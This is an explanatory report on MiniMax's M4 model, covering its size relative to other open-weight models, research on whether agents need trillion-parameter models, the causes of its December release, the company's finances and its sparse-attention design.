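No open-weight model larger than K3 appears to have come out by 6 December. Mistral AI released the weights of Mistral Large 4 on 29 October, but it has only 1 trillion parameters (Stanciuc, 2026, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*). In early November, Moonshot published K3.1 Pro, a successor to K3. *2.8 Trillion Parameters And No Partnership Label* (Hermes, 2026) gives it 2.8 trillion total and 104 billion active parameters, the same as K3. This is a weak source, a blog post by an AI system. It also describes K3.1 Pro as the first K3 model with downloadable weights, although K3's weights had been available since July.

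M4 has therefore never been the largest open-weight model, and it will not be when MiniMax publishes the weights. How wrong the July claims were depends on their wording. According to The Decoder's summary, The Information compared the planned model with Chinese models "currently on the market", which was correct on the day. Reuters compared it with every open-weight model that a Chinese company had released, and possibly every one in the world. That claim would have been true only if MiniMax had released its model before any competitor released a larger one.

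### Why the largest model need not be the best

A model's total parameter count measures how much a developer can adjust during training, but not how well the training went. MiniMax improved its scores between M2 and M2.7 without adding parameters, and in June its M3 matched DeepSeek's much larger V4-Pro on Artificial Analysis' index.

K3 is larger than M4, but 财新网 reports that, by MiniMax's own figures, M4 came first among Chinese open models on 27 of 30 scores. This shows that other factors can easily outweigh a small lead in size, but it doesn't prove that M4's design is better, because MiniMax chose the tests and M4 is more than four months newer.

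Models of similar size can also differ in how long they take on a task. ifanr gave the prompts for its stadium website to another leading Chinese model of about M4's size, which it did not name. That model took three and a half hours, and M4 took an hour and a half. This was a single task, and the difference could come from the speed of the companies' servers as well as from the models.

Developers can also make better use of the same training compute. Moonshot says in its Kimi announcement that changes to K3's architecture, training methods and data made it about 2.5 times as efficient to scale as its predecessor, Kimi K2, so K3's design can reach a given level of performance with roughly two-fifths of the compute K2 would need. If the company's own estimate is even approximately right, such improvements matter far more than a difference of 1% or 2% in total parameters.

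The software around a model can change its score even when the weights stay the same. Moonshot tested the same K3 weights on Humanity's Last Exam with and without tools. According to SemiAnalysis, the model scored 43.5 without tools and 56.0 with them.

A ranking by size also leaves out Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, two closed American models whose developers do not publish parameter counts. Moonshot acknowledges that K3 is behind both. K3, described as "the largest open-weight model," ranked fourth in the world on Artificial Analysis' index in July, with 57.1 points, before newer models came out. Lv reports that it ranked first that month on WebDev Arena, a leaderboard for building websites.

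Total size is most useful for estimating how much memory a model needs, and on that measure K3 and M4 are nearly equal. It can also say something about ability when models differ greatly in size but were trained in similar ways. M4 has more than six times as many parameters as M3, which may well have contributed to its better results. But MiniMax also changed the attention mechanism, the training and the infrastructure, so comparing the two models cannot show how much of the improvement came from size.

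## Do agents need models with trillions of parameters?

Larger models tend to do better on long tasks, but research does not show that agents need a trillion parameters, and some much smaller models work well as agents. The claim that agents need that many comes from Reuters's July story, which cited no study. In it, unnamed analysts called the trillion-parameter threshold "critical to building systems that can execute multi-step operations without human intervention." The analysts must have meant total parameters, since even Kimi K3 uses only 104 billion for each token.

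Their claim could mean any of three things:

- Larger models do better on long tasks.
- The ability to complete long tasks jumps at around a trillion parameters.
- Models with fewer than a trillion parameters cannot do such work.

### How small errors add up

Reuters also wrote that ordinary chatbots "hit mathematical limitations" in long, independent work, but did not explain them. The usual mathematical argument is that errors accumulate. If an agent gets each of n independent steps right with probability p, and a single wrong step ruins the task, it succeeds with probability pⁿ. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time completes a 100-step task 37% of the time. At 99.9% per step, it succeeds 90% of the time.

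Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn this formula around to find the task length H at which an agent's success rate falls to a chosen level s:

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

| Chance of getting a step right | Success over 10 steps | Over 100 steps | Over 1,000 steps | Length at which success falls to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 0.003% | Practically 0 | 7 steps |
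| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% | 69 steps |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% | 693 steps |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 6,931 steps |

Cutting the error rate per step to a tenth lets an agent manage tasks about ten times as long. On a test of single steps, an improvement from 99% to 99.9% would add less than one point to the score. This is why a developer might pay for a much larger model that is only slightly more accurate at each step.

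However, the formula contains only p and n, so a larger model helps only if it raises p. Better training or a tool that checks the agent's work can also raise p.

### What happens after a mistake

Real agents can repair some of their mistakes, for example when a program they have written fails to run. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, measured how often this happens in 2,518 runs in which agents repaired software, worked at a command line or analysed biological data. Human annotators marked the first wrong step in each run. After a first mistake, agents still solved the task 30.5% of the time, and in 38.5% of cases they never noticed the error.

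With 99% accuracy per step, 37% of 100-step runs contain no mistake. If agents recover in even a modest 30.5% of the others, total success rises to about 56%.

Whether agents recovered from mistakes depended on the task and the feedback they received. In software repair, agents often overlooked their mistakes but recovered because the results of their actions exposed the problem. In command-line tasks, they tended to notice that something was wrong but stayed stuck.

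A step was also roughly 11 to 14 times as likely to be wrong if the step before it was wrong. Some of this increase may be because agents make more mistakes throughout hard tasks.

*Beyond pass@1* (2026) also finds that errors are correlated, and argues that long tasks therefore fail more often than the simple formula predicts. But if the average error rate stays the same, clustering makes flawless runs more common. Suppose 1% of steps are wrong and each task has 100 steps. If errors are independent, 37% of runs contain no mistake. If all the errors fall in a tenth of the runs, 90% contain none.

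An error rate that rises during the run makes long tasks harder than the formula predicts. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) found such a rise in tests of nine models. In long runs, average accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third to 44% in the last.

*The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long agent tasks, calls independent errors "a useful null model, not an empirically confirmed law". It describes runs as splitting into those that go well and those that derail badly, for reasons researchers cannot yet reliably predict. The formula pⁿ shows why small gains matter, but it poorly predicts how often a particular agent will succeed.

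### Experiments on model size and long tasks

Sinha and colleagues tested whether size helps even when a task requires no planning or outside knowledge. They gave each model a list of five-letter words, each paired with a number between −99 and 99. Each turn, they named one word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total. They tested Qwen3 models with 4, 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Gemma3 models with 4, 12 and 27 billion.

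All but the two smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. The larger ones then kept their totals correct for longer, and the benefit of size showed no sign of levelling off, although four sizes per family are too few to establish a law. Even the best model, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns. A constant error rate would have to be at least 4.5% per turn to cause that, far higher than its error rate on the first turn, so its accuracy per turn must have dropped as the task went on.

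To find out why, the team edited the model's history of earlier turns so that it contained a chosen share of wrong answers. The more errors the history contained, the more the model made at turn 100, an effect the team calls self-conditioning. Larger models coped better with a long history, and those with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect at turn 100 when that history had no errors. But they too got worse as the share of errors increased.

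Training models to reason before answering did solve that problem. Qwen3 models that wrote out their reasoning first were just as accurate at turn 100 even when every answer in their history was wrong.

In another test, the team asked models to add several numbers in a single turn, without writing out any reasoning. Neither DeepSeek-V3, with 670 billion parameters, nor Kimi K2, with 1,026 billion, could reliably add more than six. DeepSeek-R1, a version of V3 trained to reason before answering, handled more than 100, and OpenAI's GPT-5, which also reasons first, reached 2,176. K2 had no visible advantage over V3 despite having more than a trillion parameters, whereas different training improved R1's result more than tenfold at the same size as V3.

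These tasks are artificial, and a real agent could use a calculator. The team also counted only runs without a single mistake, so models got no credit for correcting themselves.

Mittal's experiments come closer to agent work, though they are still synthetic. In one, the model had to use a tool to follow a hidden chain in which each link revealed the next. The table shows how often the six open models reached the end.

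| Model | Parameters | 2 steps | 4 steps | 8 steps | 16 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1.2 billion | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7 billion | 100% | 7% | 13% | 33% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8 billion | 100% | 73% | 7% | 13% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 70 billion | 100% | 93% | 67% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 72 billion | 100% | 100% | 87% | 13% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion | 100% | 100% | 67% | 27% |

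At eight steps, the models with at least 70 billion parameters did far better than the small ones. Above that size, larger models were not consistently better. DeepSeek-V3 is nine times as large as Qwen2.5-72B, but did worse at eight steps and better at sixteen. Across all the tasks, reliability per step rose only weakly with the logarithm of size, with a correlation of 0.36 (1 would be a perfect straight line).

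The study is too small to settle the question. Every percentage in the table is a multiple of one-fifteenth, which suggests 15 attempts per result. The gap between 13% and 27% may therefore be only two successes. The models also come from different developers and are old by the standards of late 2026.

### Do inactive parameters help?

The Qwen3 and Gemma3 models in the running-total experiment are dense, meaning they use all their parameters for every token, whereas nearly all of M4's parameters are idle for any one token. Whether agents need trillions of parameters therefore also depends on what the idle parameters contribute.

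*Parameters vs FLOPs* (Abnar, Shah and colleagues, 2025) studied this by training MoE models of many sizes, with between 0% and 98% of their experts inactive for each token. It compared models trained with the same amount of compute, mainly by their loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token.

At every compute budget, the best models had more total parameters and fewer active ones as the share of inactive experts rose, and their loss fell. Training takes about 6 × active parameters × training tokens operations. A model with fewer active parameters can therefore learn from more text for the same compute, while the additional experts give it more capacity to fit that text. The team summarised its results in a formula:

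L = a/N^α + b/D^β + c/(1−S)^λ + d/((1−S)^δ · N^γ) + e

N is the total number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and S is the share of inactive experts. The team fitted the other values to its experiments, including e, the loss that would remain with unlimited size and data. The term with N alone shrinks as the model grows, and the term with D shrinks as the training text grows. The terms with S adjust for inactive experts. In this formula, loss changes smoothly with size, with no jump at a trillion parameters.

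More parameters do not always help, because a model that is too large for its compute budget is trained on too little text to use its capacity. The calculations also leave out memory use and data movement between chips, which tend to rise with the number of experts.

The sparser models were also weaker at reading comprehension than models with the same loss but more active parameters. Abnar and colleagues suspect that the sparser models do too little computation per token, and found that writing out reasoning helped MoE models more than comparable dense ones. The weakness could matter for agents, which spend much of their time reading files and error messages.

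Tian, Chen and colleagues at the Chinese company Ant Group trained more than 300 models with up to 28 billion parameters for *Towards Greater Leverage* (2025). They defined "efficiency leverage" as the compute a dense model needs to reach a given loss, divided by the compute a mixture-of-experts model needs to reach it. This ratio rose as the share of active experts fell, and it rose further with more training compute.

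Tian and colleagues then checked their prediction with two models trained on the same trillion tokens, an MoE model with 17.5 billion total and 0.85 billion active parameters and a dense model with 6.1 billion parameters. The MoE model did slightly better with less than a seventh of the compute. It performed like a dense model with about a third of its total parameters, or seven times its active ones. They conclude that neither the total nor the active parameter count alone is a reliable guide to ability. A threshold based only on total parameters would therefore group together models with very different abilities.

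Work from 2026 partly confirms these findings. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* reports new training runs in which the best models again had more total parameters, fewer active ones and a lower loss as the share of inactive experts grew. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* derives a theoretical upper limit on a model's error, which depends mainly on active parameters and training data. Extra experts raise this limit slightly because the router has more choices to learn. Real models can do better than the limit, so the experiments are better evidence of what extra experts contribute.

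Together, the experiments support MiniMax's decision to add mostly inactive parameters, but they used much smaller training budgets. The largest budget in the work by Abnar and colleagues was 10²¹ operations. By their rule of thumb, pre-training MiniMax's M2 took about 1.7 × 10²⁴ operations, some 1,700 times as many. The experiments also measured how well models predict text and answer short questions, not whether they can complete a long task.

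### Agents with far fewer parameters

Several models well below a trillion parameters do well on agent benchmarks. The American company Ricursive Intelligence reports that its Ripple-65B Preview scored 80.52 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work. *Dense 65B models challenge MoE on agentic coding* (O'Shei, 2026) places it just ahead of two much larger American open-weight models, Reflection Beam with 501 billion parameters and Meta's Muse Spark Open with 816 billion. MiniMax's M3, with 428 billion, scored 66.0 on the same benchmark in June.

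Ripple is dense, so it uses all 65 billion of its parameters for each token, almost exactly as many as M4 uses. It needs far less memory than M4 but about the same amount of computation. Its benchmark score, which is Ricursive's own figure, is good evidence against a threshold in total parameters, but it does not show that an agent can work with very little computation. Ricursive puts the training cost at $32 million and attributes this low figure to experiments on smaller models and to artificial environments for reinforcement learning.

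Much smaller models can solve some real programming tasks. In *SWE-PreTrain*, Chai (2026) trained models only on records of coding agents at work and tested them on 91 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which agents fix real problems in public software. A model with 22.8 million parameters, not counting those that represent its vocabulary, solved 3 of the tasks, and one with 905 million solved 34.

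Chai's results also show how much size can matter. The larger model was about 40 times the size of the smaller one and solved 11 times as many tasks. Neither model comes close to a general-purpose agent. Both learned from the work of agents that were presumably based on much larger models, so they may have depended on large models indirectly.

### Gains without a larger model

Developers can also improve an agent without making its model larger, as MiniMax did between M2 and M2.7. The *Pistis Technical Report* (2026) describes a smaller gain from further training, which raised a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model's average over 18 agent benchmarks from 75.7 to 78.3 and a 9-billion-parameter model's from 71.5 to 74.7. Much of the gain came from searching with images as well as text. Some of the benchmarks test skills such as reading charts, so the averages are weak evidence of how well the models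 handle long tasks.

Checking an agent's work can help more. Rahman and colleagues asked six large models to find the first mistake in an agent's run. None found it in more than a third of software or command-line runs, and the larger models did no better. The team then trained Scout, a 4-billion-parameter model, to find these mistakes, and it outperformed all six.

When an agent tried each task several times and Scout chose the best attempt, success on Terminal-Bench rose from 81.8% to 90.2%, eliminating nearly half of the failures. The gains were smaller on SWE-bench, from 75.6% to 78.0%, and on a test of biological data analysis, from 50.1% to 53.2%. Running several complete attempts per task multiplies the cost, and a capable agent still has to make the attempts.

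Changing the ordinary software around a model may achieve less. *ShellBench* (Ewington-Pitsos, 2026) tested 12 models on 100 everyday computer tasks, using five agent programs that give models their tools and instructions. Across 53,100 attempts, the average success rate ranged only from 42.9% with the weakest program to 45.2% with the strongest. The choice of model mattered more. The best, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, passed 62.5% of attempts, while GPT-6.1 Sol passed 61.4% at about a sixth of the cost. These results do not show that size explains the differences between models, because OpenAI does not publish parameter counts.

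It is also unclear how much of an agent's history the software should keep. Sinha and colleagues found that models lasted longer when given only the most recent turns, because this hid their earlier mistakes. In Mittal's tests, however, shortening the history made performance decline faster.

### Is there a threshold near a trillion?

A threshold could appear on a particular benchmark even if models improve smoothly. If each task requires 1,000 correct steps, raising accuracy per step from 99% to 99.99% raises the success rate from almost zero to 90%. If the first model to reach that accuracy had a trillion parameters, its size might seem to have made the difference. This may be what the analysts had in mind. But on shorter tasks the jump would come at a lower accuracy per step, and better training would let a smaller model reach the required accuracy.

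Models with more than a trillion parameters also tend to be recent, expensive and heavily trained, so their success alone is not evidence that agents need that many. A proper test would train several models on either side of a trillion with the same data and reinforcement learning, then give them the same long tasks, but none of the studies above does this.

Having far more than a trillion parameters doesn't guarantee success either. Terminal-Bench-Science, a benchmark led by researchers at Stanford University, has 70 tasks from scientists' own work. Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, solved 7.1% of them, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 solved 30.0%. Both used Anthropic's agent software, which may have favoured Claude. K3 did much better in a programming test that Moonshot describes in its Kimi announcement. Given up to 24 hours to speed up programs for AI chips, it was competitive with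 Claude Fable 5 and well ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol.

The claim is defensible only in its mildest form, which is that with similar training and enough compute, a larger model will usually do better on long tasks. MiniMax similarly argues in its M4 announcement that greater size "unlocks the ability to solve more complex, frontier-level problems". It does not name a size at which this happens, and its own products do not suggest that agents need a trillion parameters. Six weeks before M4, the company launched M3.1 Flash, which has 428 billion parameters, 23 billion of them active. MiniMax designed it for coding, agents and computer use, according to TechNode's *MiniMax releases open weights for 428-billion-parameter M3.1 Flash model* (2026).

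## Why did the model arrive in December and not in the third quarter?

M4 could not have come out in the third quarter, because MiniMax was still pre-training it when the quarter ended. Pre-training finished around early October, and reinforcement learning, testing and launch preparations took another two months. MiniMax has described several problems that slowed its work, above all a shortage of computing power, but does not appear to have explained the release date.

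The July reports also gave the third quarter only as the earliest date. TMTPost reports that MiniMax set a looser schedule on its 26 August results call, planning to release M3.1, M3 Pro and the video model H3.1 within about six months. M4 met that schedule. Investors may have expected it sooner, since another TMTPost article says that Goldman Sachs notes forecast M3 Pro for September or October.

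### What MiniMax released in the meantime

The video model H3 came out on 31 July with open weights. According to TMTPost, it produces clips of up to 15 seconds, with sound, for 0.8 yuan a second, about a third of what comparable models cost. Developers downloaded it more than 24 million times in three weeks.

MiniMax released no new language model for more than four months after M3, while its competitors released several. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in July, Zhipu released GLM-5.3 on 14 August, and DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash on 10 September and cut its prices again. Huxiu reports that MiniMax's management admitted on the August call that its releases had fallen slightly behind.

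M3.1 Flash ended the gap on 19 October, and MiniMax published its weights four days later. It is the same size as M3 but much cheaper to use, as the prices in 财新网's *MiniMax沉寂4个多月后再发新文本模型 大幅降价抢性价比市场* (2026) show:

| Yuan per million tokens | M3, inputs under 512,000 tokens | M3, longer inputs | M3.1 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| New input | 2.1 | 4.2 | 1 |
| Input the server has already processed | 0.42 | 0.84 | 0.1 |
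| Output | 8.4 | 16.8 | 4 |

MiniMax puts the overall saving at 70%. The cuts range from 52% for new input and output in short tasks to 88% for reused input in long ones. Agents benefit most, because they resend their history at every step.

### The fall in the shares

The cheaper model did not impress investors. On 22 October MiniMax's shares closed at HK$160.70, below their January offer price of HK$165. 财新网's *MiniMax港股破发 市场为何重估AI模型公司？* (2026) puts the company's market value that day at HK$56.6 billion, down from about HK$430 billion in March.

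| Date | Share price (HK$) | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 9 January | 165 (offer price) | Hong Kong listing |
| 18 March | 1,330 (day's high) | Peak |
| 20 July | 193.10 (low) | Second trading day after Kimi K3's announcement |
| 26 August | 303 (close) | Half-year results |
| 20 October | 168.30 (day's low) | Day after M3.1 Flash |
| 22 October | 160.70 (close) | First fall below the offer price |

财新网 linked the fall in MiniMax's share price to the company's long wait for a highly capable model and to a worldwide fall in technology shares. 凤凰网's *MiniMax股价跌破IPO发行价，回吐自1月上市以来全部涨幅* (2026) also blamed high costs and price cuts by competitors, including OpenAI and Anthropic.

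The model's delay cannot explain all of the fall in MiniMax's share price. Zhipu had released two well-timed models since June, yet its shares dropped 7.1% on the same day and stood about 85% below their peak, according to Eastmoney's *MiniMax破发！大模型价格战白热化 双雄回撤均超八成* (2026). MiniMax's shares were down 88% from their peak. Still, they rose by up to 48% the day after M4's launch, which suggests that investors had been waiting for a stronger model.

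### The shortage of computing power

MiniMax subtitled its M4 announcement "The Intelligence Frontier Under Compute Constraints" and wrote that these constraints make it "extra difficult" to train very large models. It named high-bandwidth memory (HBM) capacity as a primary limit and described supplies in China as relatively limited.

A rough estimate shows how much hardware M4 needed. If MiniMax used as much text as for M2, 29.2 trillion tokens, the rule of 6 × active parameters × tokens gives:

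6 × 66 billion × 29.2 trillion ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations

An Nvidia H800 chip might sustain 300 trillion operations a second during pre-training, about 30% of its peak. At that rate, pre-training would take about 10.7 million chip-hours, or three months on about 5,000 chips.

Research had to share chips with customers, who used 20 times as many tokens in July as in January. MiniMax told investors that it moves computing power to evaluation and tests of new algorithms at night, when customer demand drops. Reinforcement learning and evaluation, which are separate from the main training run, take up 30–40% of the company's research computing.

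Huxiu argues that MiniMax also held back its language models by working on video at the same time. The effect was probably modest. Yicai reports that MiniMax's founder, Yan Junjie, said in August that text models received about four times the training resources of video models. At that ratio, giving up video would have increased the resources for text by only about a quarter.

MiniMax was trying to obtain much more computing capacity while M4 was in training. Alibaba owns about 11% of MiniMax, so Hong Kong's listing rules require a yearly cap on MiniMax's purchases from Alibaba's cloud business. On 26 August the two companies agreed to raise the 2026 cap from $115 million to $300 million, subject to shareholders' approval, according to MiniMax's *Revision of Annual Caps for Continuing Connected Transactions* (2026). MiniMax had spent $75.6 million in the first half, so the old cap left $39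 million for the second half and the new one left $224 million. The old cap may have held back purchases for a time, but MiniMax could also rent from other suppliers.

The shortage is therefore the most likely main cause of the late release. This is still an inference, because none of these statements gives the amount of time lost.

### US export controls

American export controls probably contributed to the shortage. Since October 2022, companies have needed a US government licence to sell the most powerful AI chips to China. Nvidia then designed the H800 for Chinese customers, a version of its H100 with slower connections between chips, but the government restricted that too in October 2023. In December 2024 it extended the controls to HBM.

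In 2025 the government blocked sales of the H20, a weaker Nvidia chip, and then allowed them again. In January 2026 it agreed to consider licences for the stronger H200 case by case, while keeping a stricter policy for Nvidia's newest chips. Because the policy changed so often, the January rule is a poor guide to what MiniMax could buy by the autumn. When M4 came out, 财新网 noted that the market was still worried about a shortage of computing power for Chinese models.

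### The move to Chinese chips

MiniMax's move to Chinese chips is documented too, but it could have either delayed M4 or brought it forward. On 26 August the company was adapting M3 and H3 to these chips, according to 每经网's *MiniMax：推进M3和H3的国产芯片适配 大规模国产算力集群将上线* (2026). It expected a large cluster of them to start work soon and gradually take on customers' requests. It also expected Chinese chips to handle a larger share of its work in the fourth quarter, at a lower cost per token.

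Adapting software to a new kind of chip takes engineers' time, which could have slowed M4. But every request that moved to a Chinese chip freed capacity on other chips, possibly for training.

The new cluster is unlikely to have done much of M4's pre-training, which ended only about six weeks after the August call. MiniMax says it used several chip platforms in most stages of M4's development, including pre-training, but those platforms could include smaller clusters or different generations of foreign chips. Chinese chips probably mattered more for the later stages and for serving the finished model.

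### Rebuilding after M3

Yan admitted on the August call that MiniMax had made mistakes in judgement and execution while developing M3, and that its systems for evaluating models were poor. The company rebuilt its research infrastructure afterwards. It planned to use M3.1 to get this infrastructure working properly, and M3 Pro to push size and training further.

This work may well have delayed M4. Unlike the final stages of training, it affected the period before October, so it could explain why the model missed the third quarter. MiniMax has confirmed the rebuilding, but its effect on the schedule is again an inference.

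### More reinforcement learning

The expanded reinforcement learning that MiniMax promised in August used 20% as much compute as M4's pre-training. Most of this work normally follows pre-training, so it can help explain the two months from October to December but not why pre-training ran past the third quarter.

Compute alone does not easily explain even those two months. If pre-training took three months, a stage that used 20% as much compute would take about 18 days on the same chips at the same efficiency. Reinforcement learning is usually less efficient, because the model has to write out its attempts token by token and wait for tools to respond. It could therefore have filled much of the two months, but there is no evidence that it took longer than MiniMax had planned.

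### Pressure from Kimi K3

K3 put MiniMax under pressure, but there is little sign that MiniMax delayed M4 to improve it in response. MiniMax's shares fell about 25% in the two trading days after Moonshot announced K3. A TMTPost commentary in August argued that a new model now had to match either K3's ability or DeepSeek's prices to survive.

That gave MiniMax reason to improve its model, but also to release it quickly. M4 is nearly the same size as the model described in the July reports. Management had earlier wanted M3 Pro to match Claude Opus, but in August it put more emphasis on cost and speed, according to Huxiu. If K3 had raised MiniMax's ambitions, management would probably have put more emphasis on capability instead.

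Part of the design was also in place by August, when MiniMax said M3 Pro would use a second version of its sparse attention. M4 uses that version.

### Could MiniMax afford M4?

MiniMax had enough money for a model of this size, although it was losing far more than it earned. The figures for the first half of 2026 come from MiniMax's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026):

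| | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $30.4 million | $116.6 million |
| Gross margin | 12.1% | 17.9% |
| Research and development | $124.3 million | $296.9 million |
| Net loss | $402.2 million | $358.0 million |
| Adjusted net loss | $138.7 million | $293.0 million |

The net loss shrank only because a non-cash charge for revaluing financial liabilities fell by $223 million, after MiniMax's preferred shares became ordinary shares at the listing. The adjusted loss, which excludes that charge, share-based pay and listing costs, more than doubled. Research spending was 2.5 times revenue and rose mainly because MiniMax rented more computing power for training.

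At $2 per chip per hour, roughly what MiniMax paid for M1, the pre-training run estimated above would cost about $21 million. Adding 20% for reinforcement learning brings the total to about $26 million, less than a tenth of MiniMax's research spending in the first half. The full cost of developing M4 must be much higher, because it includes staff, experiments and failed runs. But MiniMax could have afforded several times $26 million, so the supply of chips probably limited it more than money did.

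The company had $1.32 billion at the end of June, and in July it raised about $2.03 billion after costs. It plans to spend $1.62 billion of the new money on AI infrastructure and model research by the end of 2027, or about $93 million a month on top of its earlier spending. With the first half's adjusted loss of $49 million a month, that comes to about $141 million a month. At that rate, the combined $3.35 billion would last two years, the low end of Huxiu's estimate of two to three years.

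MiniMax's thin gross margin makes it harder to reduce these losses. Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct cost of providing the service. It was 17.9%, higher than a year earlier but well below the 33.5% of the second half of 2025. Management blamed the drop partly on the free tokens it gave customers after the dispute over M3's prices. It expected some improvement in the second half of 2026, but not a return to 33.5%.

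The October price cut may make even that difficult. Yan wanted M3.1 to cost about 67% less to run than M3 did at launch. But MiniMax had already halved M3's prices in June, so new input for M3.1 Flash costs customers about 76% less than it did for M3 at launch. Unless running costs fell by more than the target, MiniMax now earns a lower margin on each token.

### The dispute over annualised revenue

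MiniMax also announced in August that its annual recurring revenue (ARR) had passed $800 million, nearly seven times its first-half revenue. ARR is an estimate of what a company would earn in a year if its current sales continued. It can far exceed past revenue when a company is growing fast, so the gap alone does not mean the number is wrong.

The dispute is about how MiniMax calculates its annualized revenue. According to Huxiu, management told analysts that it multiplies one week's revenue by 52. The usual method is to multiply a month's revenue by 12. A promotion or a new feature can lift sales for a single week, and MiniMax's calculation projects that week's sales over the whole year.

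Fast growth also raises the weekly figure, even without an unusual week. MiniMax reported ARR of $400 million in May and $800 million in August, or growth of about 26% a month. At that pace, sales in the last week of a month are roughly a tenth higher than the month's average. The monthly method would therefore give a figure nearer $700 million than $800 million.

Reported revenue is a partial check on MiniMax's ARR figures, which were $150 million for February, about $300 million for April and $400 million for May. Second-quarter revenue was 81.8% higher than first-quarter revenue, which puts the two quarters at about $41 million and $75 million, or $165 million and $301 million annualized. The ARR figures were therefore realistic early in the year and perhaps somewhat high by the end of the second quarter.

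The August figure has no such check yet, because MiniMax has not reported second-half revenue. The company has also since cut its prices. At M3.1 Flash's rates, customers who switch from M3 would have to use two to four times as many new input and output tokens to bring in the same revenue.

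## How does M4 reduce its need for memory and top-end chips?

For each new token, M4 uses only a small part of a long text. It also stores less data about each token than earlier MiniMax models did, and keeps most of that data on solid-state drives (SSDs) instead of in high-bandwidth memory (HBM). This helps MiniMax run the model on Huawei chips with far less memory and computing power than Nvidia's best. MiniMax reports that M4 on a Huawei chip has three times the throughput of a rival model on an Nvidia chip, but that figure reflects differences in both the chips and the models.

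### Attention and the KV cache

Attention is the part of each layer that brings information from earlier tokens into the current one. In "She returned the ticket because it was too expensive", for example, the token "it" needs information from "ticket". Every layer computes three lists of numbers for each token: a query, a key and a value. To process the current token, the layer compares that token's query q with the key kᵢ of each earlier token i, then mixes the values vᵢ according to how well they match:

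sᵢ = (q · kᵢ) / √d
αᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)
o = Σᵢ αᵢ vᵢ

Here sᵢ is the score of token i, d is the length of the lists, αᵢ is the weight of token i (the weights add up to 1), and o is the result.

A token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so its key and value do not change as the text grows. The software that runs the model can therefore compute them once and keep them in the KV cache.

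A model runs in two stages. In prefill, the model processes the whole input and fills the cache. In decoding, it writes its answer one token at a time and reads from the cache at every step.

### Why long contexts fill HBM

Each layer runs several attention calculations side by side, called heads. In older designs every head has its own keys and values, but most recent models let a group of query heads share one key-value head, which makes the cache smaller. The size of the cache is then:

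bytes per token = layers × key-value heads × numbers per head × 2 × bytes per number

The factor of 2 is needed because each head stores both a key and a value. This example uses M4's actual 68 layers and assumes 8 key-value heads of 128 numbers each, at 2 bytes per number.

| Illustrative cache size | 1 token | 100,000 tokens | 1 million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 key-value heads | 279 KB | 28 GB | 279 GB |
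| 1 shared key-value head | 35 KB | 3.5 GB | 35 GB |

All users share one copy of the weights, but each conversation needs its own cache. With 8 heads, five conversations of 100,000 tokens would take up nearly all of the 144 GB on a Huawei 950DT chip and leave no room for the weights.

A large cache also slows decoding. Decoding time depends mainly on how many bytes of weights and cache the chips read, according to Xiaomi's *Full-Pipeline Inference Optimization for MiMo-V2.5 Series*, and for long texts the cache can be much larger than the weights. With full attention, the chips read the entire cache for every new token. At 4 TB a second, roughly the memory speed of a 950DT, reading 279 GB takes 70 milliseconds, so the user would get at most 14 tokens a second.

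### How MiniMax Sparse Attention works

M3 reduced this reading with MiniMax Sparse Attention (MSA), which Lai, Xu and colleagues (2026) describe in *MiniMax Sparse Attention*. A small extra component, the indexer, first decides which parts of the text are worth reading. For each new token, every MSA layer does the following:

1. It divides the text so far into blocks of 128 tokens.
2. It scores each token j by comparing a short index query q′ with that token's index key k′ⱼ.
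3. It gives each block b the score of its best token.
4. It selects the 16 blocks with the highest scores, always including the block that contains the current token.
5. It runs ordinary attention on the tokens in those blocks and ignores the rest.

Steps 2 and 3 amount to one formula:

M_b = max over j in b of (q′ · k′ⱼ) / √d′

M_b is the score of block b, and d′ is the length of the index lists. The formula takes the maximum rather than the average, so one relevant line in a long, irrelevant file is enough to get its block selected.

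The layer reads at most 16 blocks of 128 tokens, or 2,048 tokens, however long the text is. A million tokens make about 7,800 blocks, so it reads about 0.2% of them. Each group of query heads selects its own blocks, so different groups can read different passages.

The indexer needs its own training signal because it either selects a block or leaves it out, and ordinary training cannot work through such an all-or-nothing choice. MiniMax therefore trains the indexer to match the main attention's weights on the selected tokens. The model uses full attention for the first part of training, so that the indexer learns which blocks matter before it starts selecting them.

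### What the tests of MSA found

Lai and colleagues compared three versions of a model with 109 billion total and 6 billion active parameters, each trained on 3 trillion tokens. One used full attention throughout, one used MSA almost from the start, and one switched from full attention to MSA after 2.6 trillion tokens.

| Test | Full attention | MSA from the start | Switched to MSA |
|---|---|---|---|
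| MMLU (general knowledge) | 67.0 | 67.2 | 66.8 |
| BBH (reasoning) | 67.7 | 66.6 | 66.1 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 76.2 | 77.7 | 73.7 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 61.0 | 64.0 | 57.9 |
| RULER, 32,000 tokens (finding facts in long texts) | 75.0 | 77.5 | 75.7 |

The version trained with MSA from the start did about as well as the one with full attention, and sometimes better. The version that switched to MSA later lost a few points in mathematics and programming. Each version was trained only once, so small differences could be due to chance.

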